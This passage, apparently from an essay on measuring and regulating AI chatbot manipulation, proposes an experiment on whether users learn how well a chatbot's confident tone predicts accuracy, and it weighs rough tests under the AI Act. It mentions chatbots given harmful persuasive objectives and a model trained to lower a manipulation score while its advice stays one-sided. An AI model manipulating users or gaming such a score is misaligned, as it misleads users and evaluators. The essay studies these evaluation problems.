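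This is a large effect, but every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful objective, so distrust was always the right response. An early version of the interface labelled tactics such as appeals to authority and scarcity, which can be accurate. To find out whether labels help people tell good advice from bad, researchers would have to label honest advice too. If people then rejected good and bad advice alike, the labels would be making them suspicious but not improving their judgment.

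People's answers after they learn how they were influenced can mislead in both directions. A guru's follower may stand by everything because the guru has taught him to dismiss criticism. Someone else may give up a true belief because she resents the way she acquired it. The wording of the disclosure also affects the answer. "The chatbot manipulated you" tends to prompt a different response from "the company trained the chatbot to sound confident". Some choices, such as a vote, can't be undone by the time anyone explains the influence.

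### An experiment on the confident chatbot

One experiment could apply all three measures to the confident chatbot. About 400 people would first see a chatbot answer 50 factual questions, each with two options. It would get 40 right, and would sound assured on 30 of the 50 and hedge on the rest. There would be two versions:

| | Right when assured | Right when hedged | Validity of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
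| Informative tone | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 33 points |
| Uninformative tone | 24 of 30 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |

The uninformative version varies its tone at random because a chatbot that always sounded assured would leave no differences in tone to compare. Half the people using each version would see the correct answer after every question, and the other half would not.

Everyone would then see 20 new answers, half of them wrong, and say how likely each was to be right, without getting feedback. The researchers would randomize the tone of each answer for each person. If people learn how well tone predicts accuracy, those who had feedback should give tone much more weight after the informative version than after the uninformative one. If feedback makes no difference, their trust in the tone is probably habit. The researchers could also check whether an assured tone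 increases belief in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

Finally, the researchers would tell participants that the tone of the last 20 answers was random and let them revise their ratings. Anyone who had been treating the tone as evidence should now ignore it. Because people may stick to ratings they have already given, another group should learn that the tone is random before rating anything.

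With 100 people in each of the four main groups, the experiment could probably detect a difference of about 8 points between two groups. This assumes that ratings vary by about 25 points for reasons other than tone, and that the influence of tone varies by about 15 points from person to person.

Such an experiment would show whether people weigh the tone sensibly, but not whether a company had manipulated its users. On most accounts, manipulation also depends on why the company's chatbot sounds as it does. Factual questions with two options also differ greatly from the questions people might ask a chatbot about a divorce or a lump they have found.

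### The case for keeping a rough test

Regulators and evaluators may not need all this. A ban with heavy fines should cover only clear cases, and the bypassing test handles some of these well, such as images shown too briefly for anyone to notice. Courts routinely apply vague terms like "reasonable" without an agreed definition. The AI Act does not have to cover every case, because EU consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, even when they cause no significant harm.

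Evaluators can similarly argue that a crude count may be enough to show whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one, provided that its errors affect both models about equally. A rise from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent would be worth investigating even if some of the counted responses were accurate warnings.

This is a good defence of using rough tests to ban the worst systems and to decide what to investigate. It is much weaker when a company uses the score to show that its chatbot is safe, or trains the chatbot to improve the score. Suppose that 88 of a chatbot's 1,000 responses contain a cue, and that 30 of these are accurate warnings. If the company trains away all the cues, users lose the 30 warnings, while the other 912 responses may be as one-sided as before. Before a company treats a low score as reassuring, it should at least test whether the chatbot's advice changes when the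 facts change.
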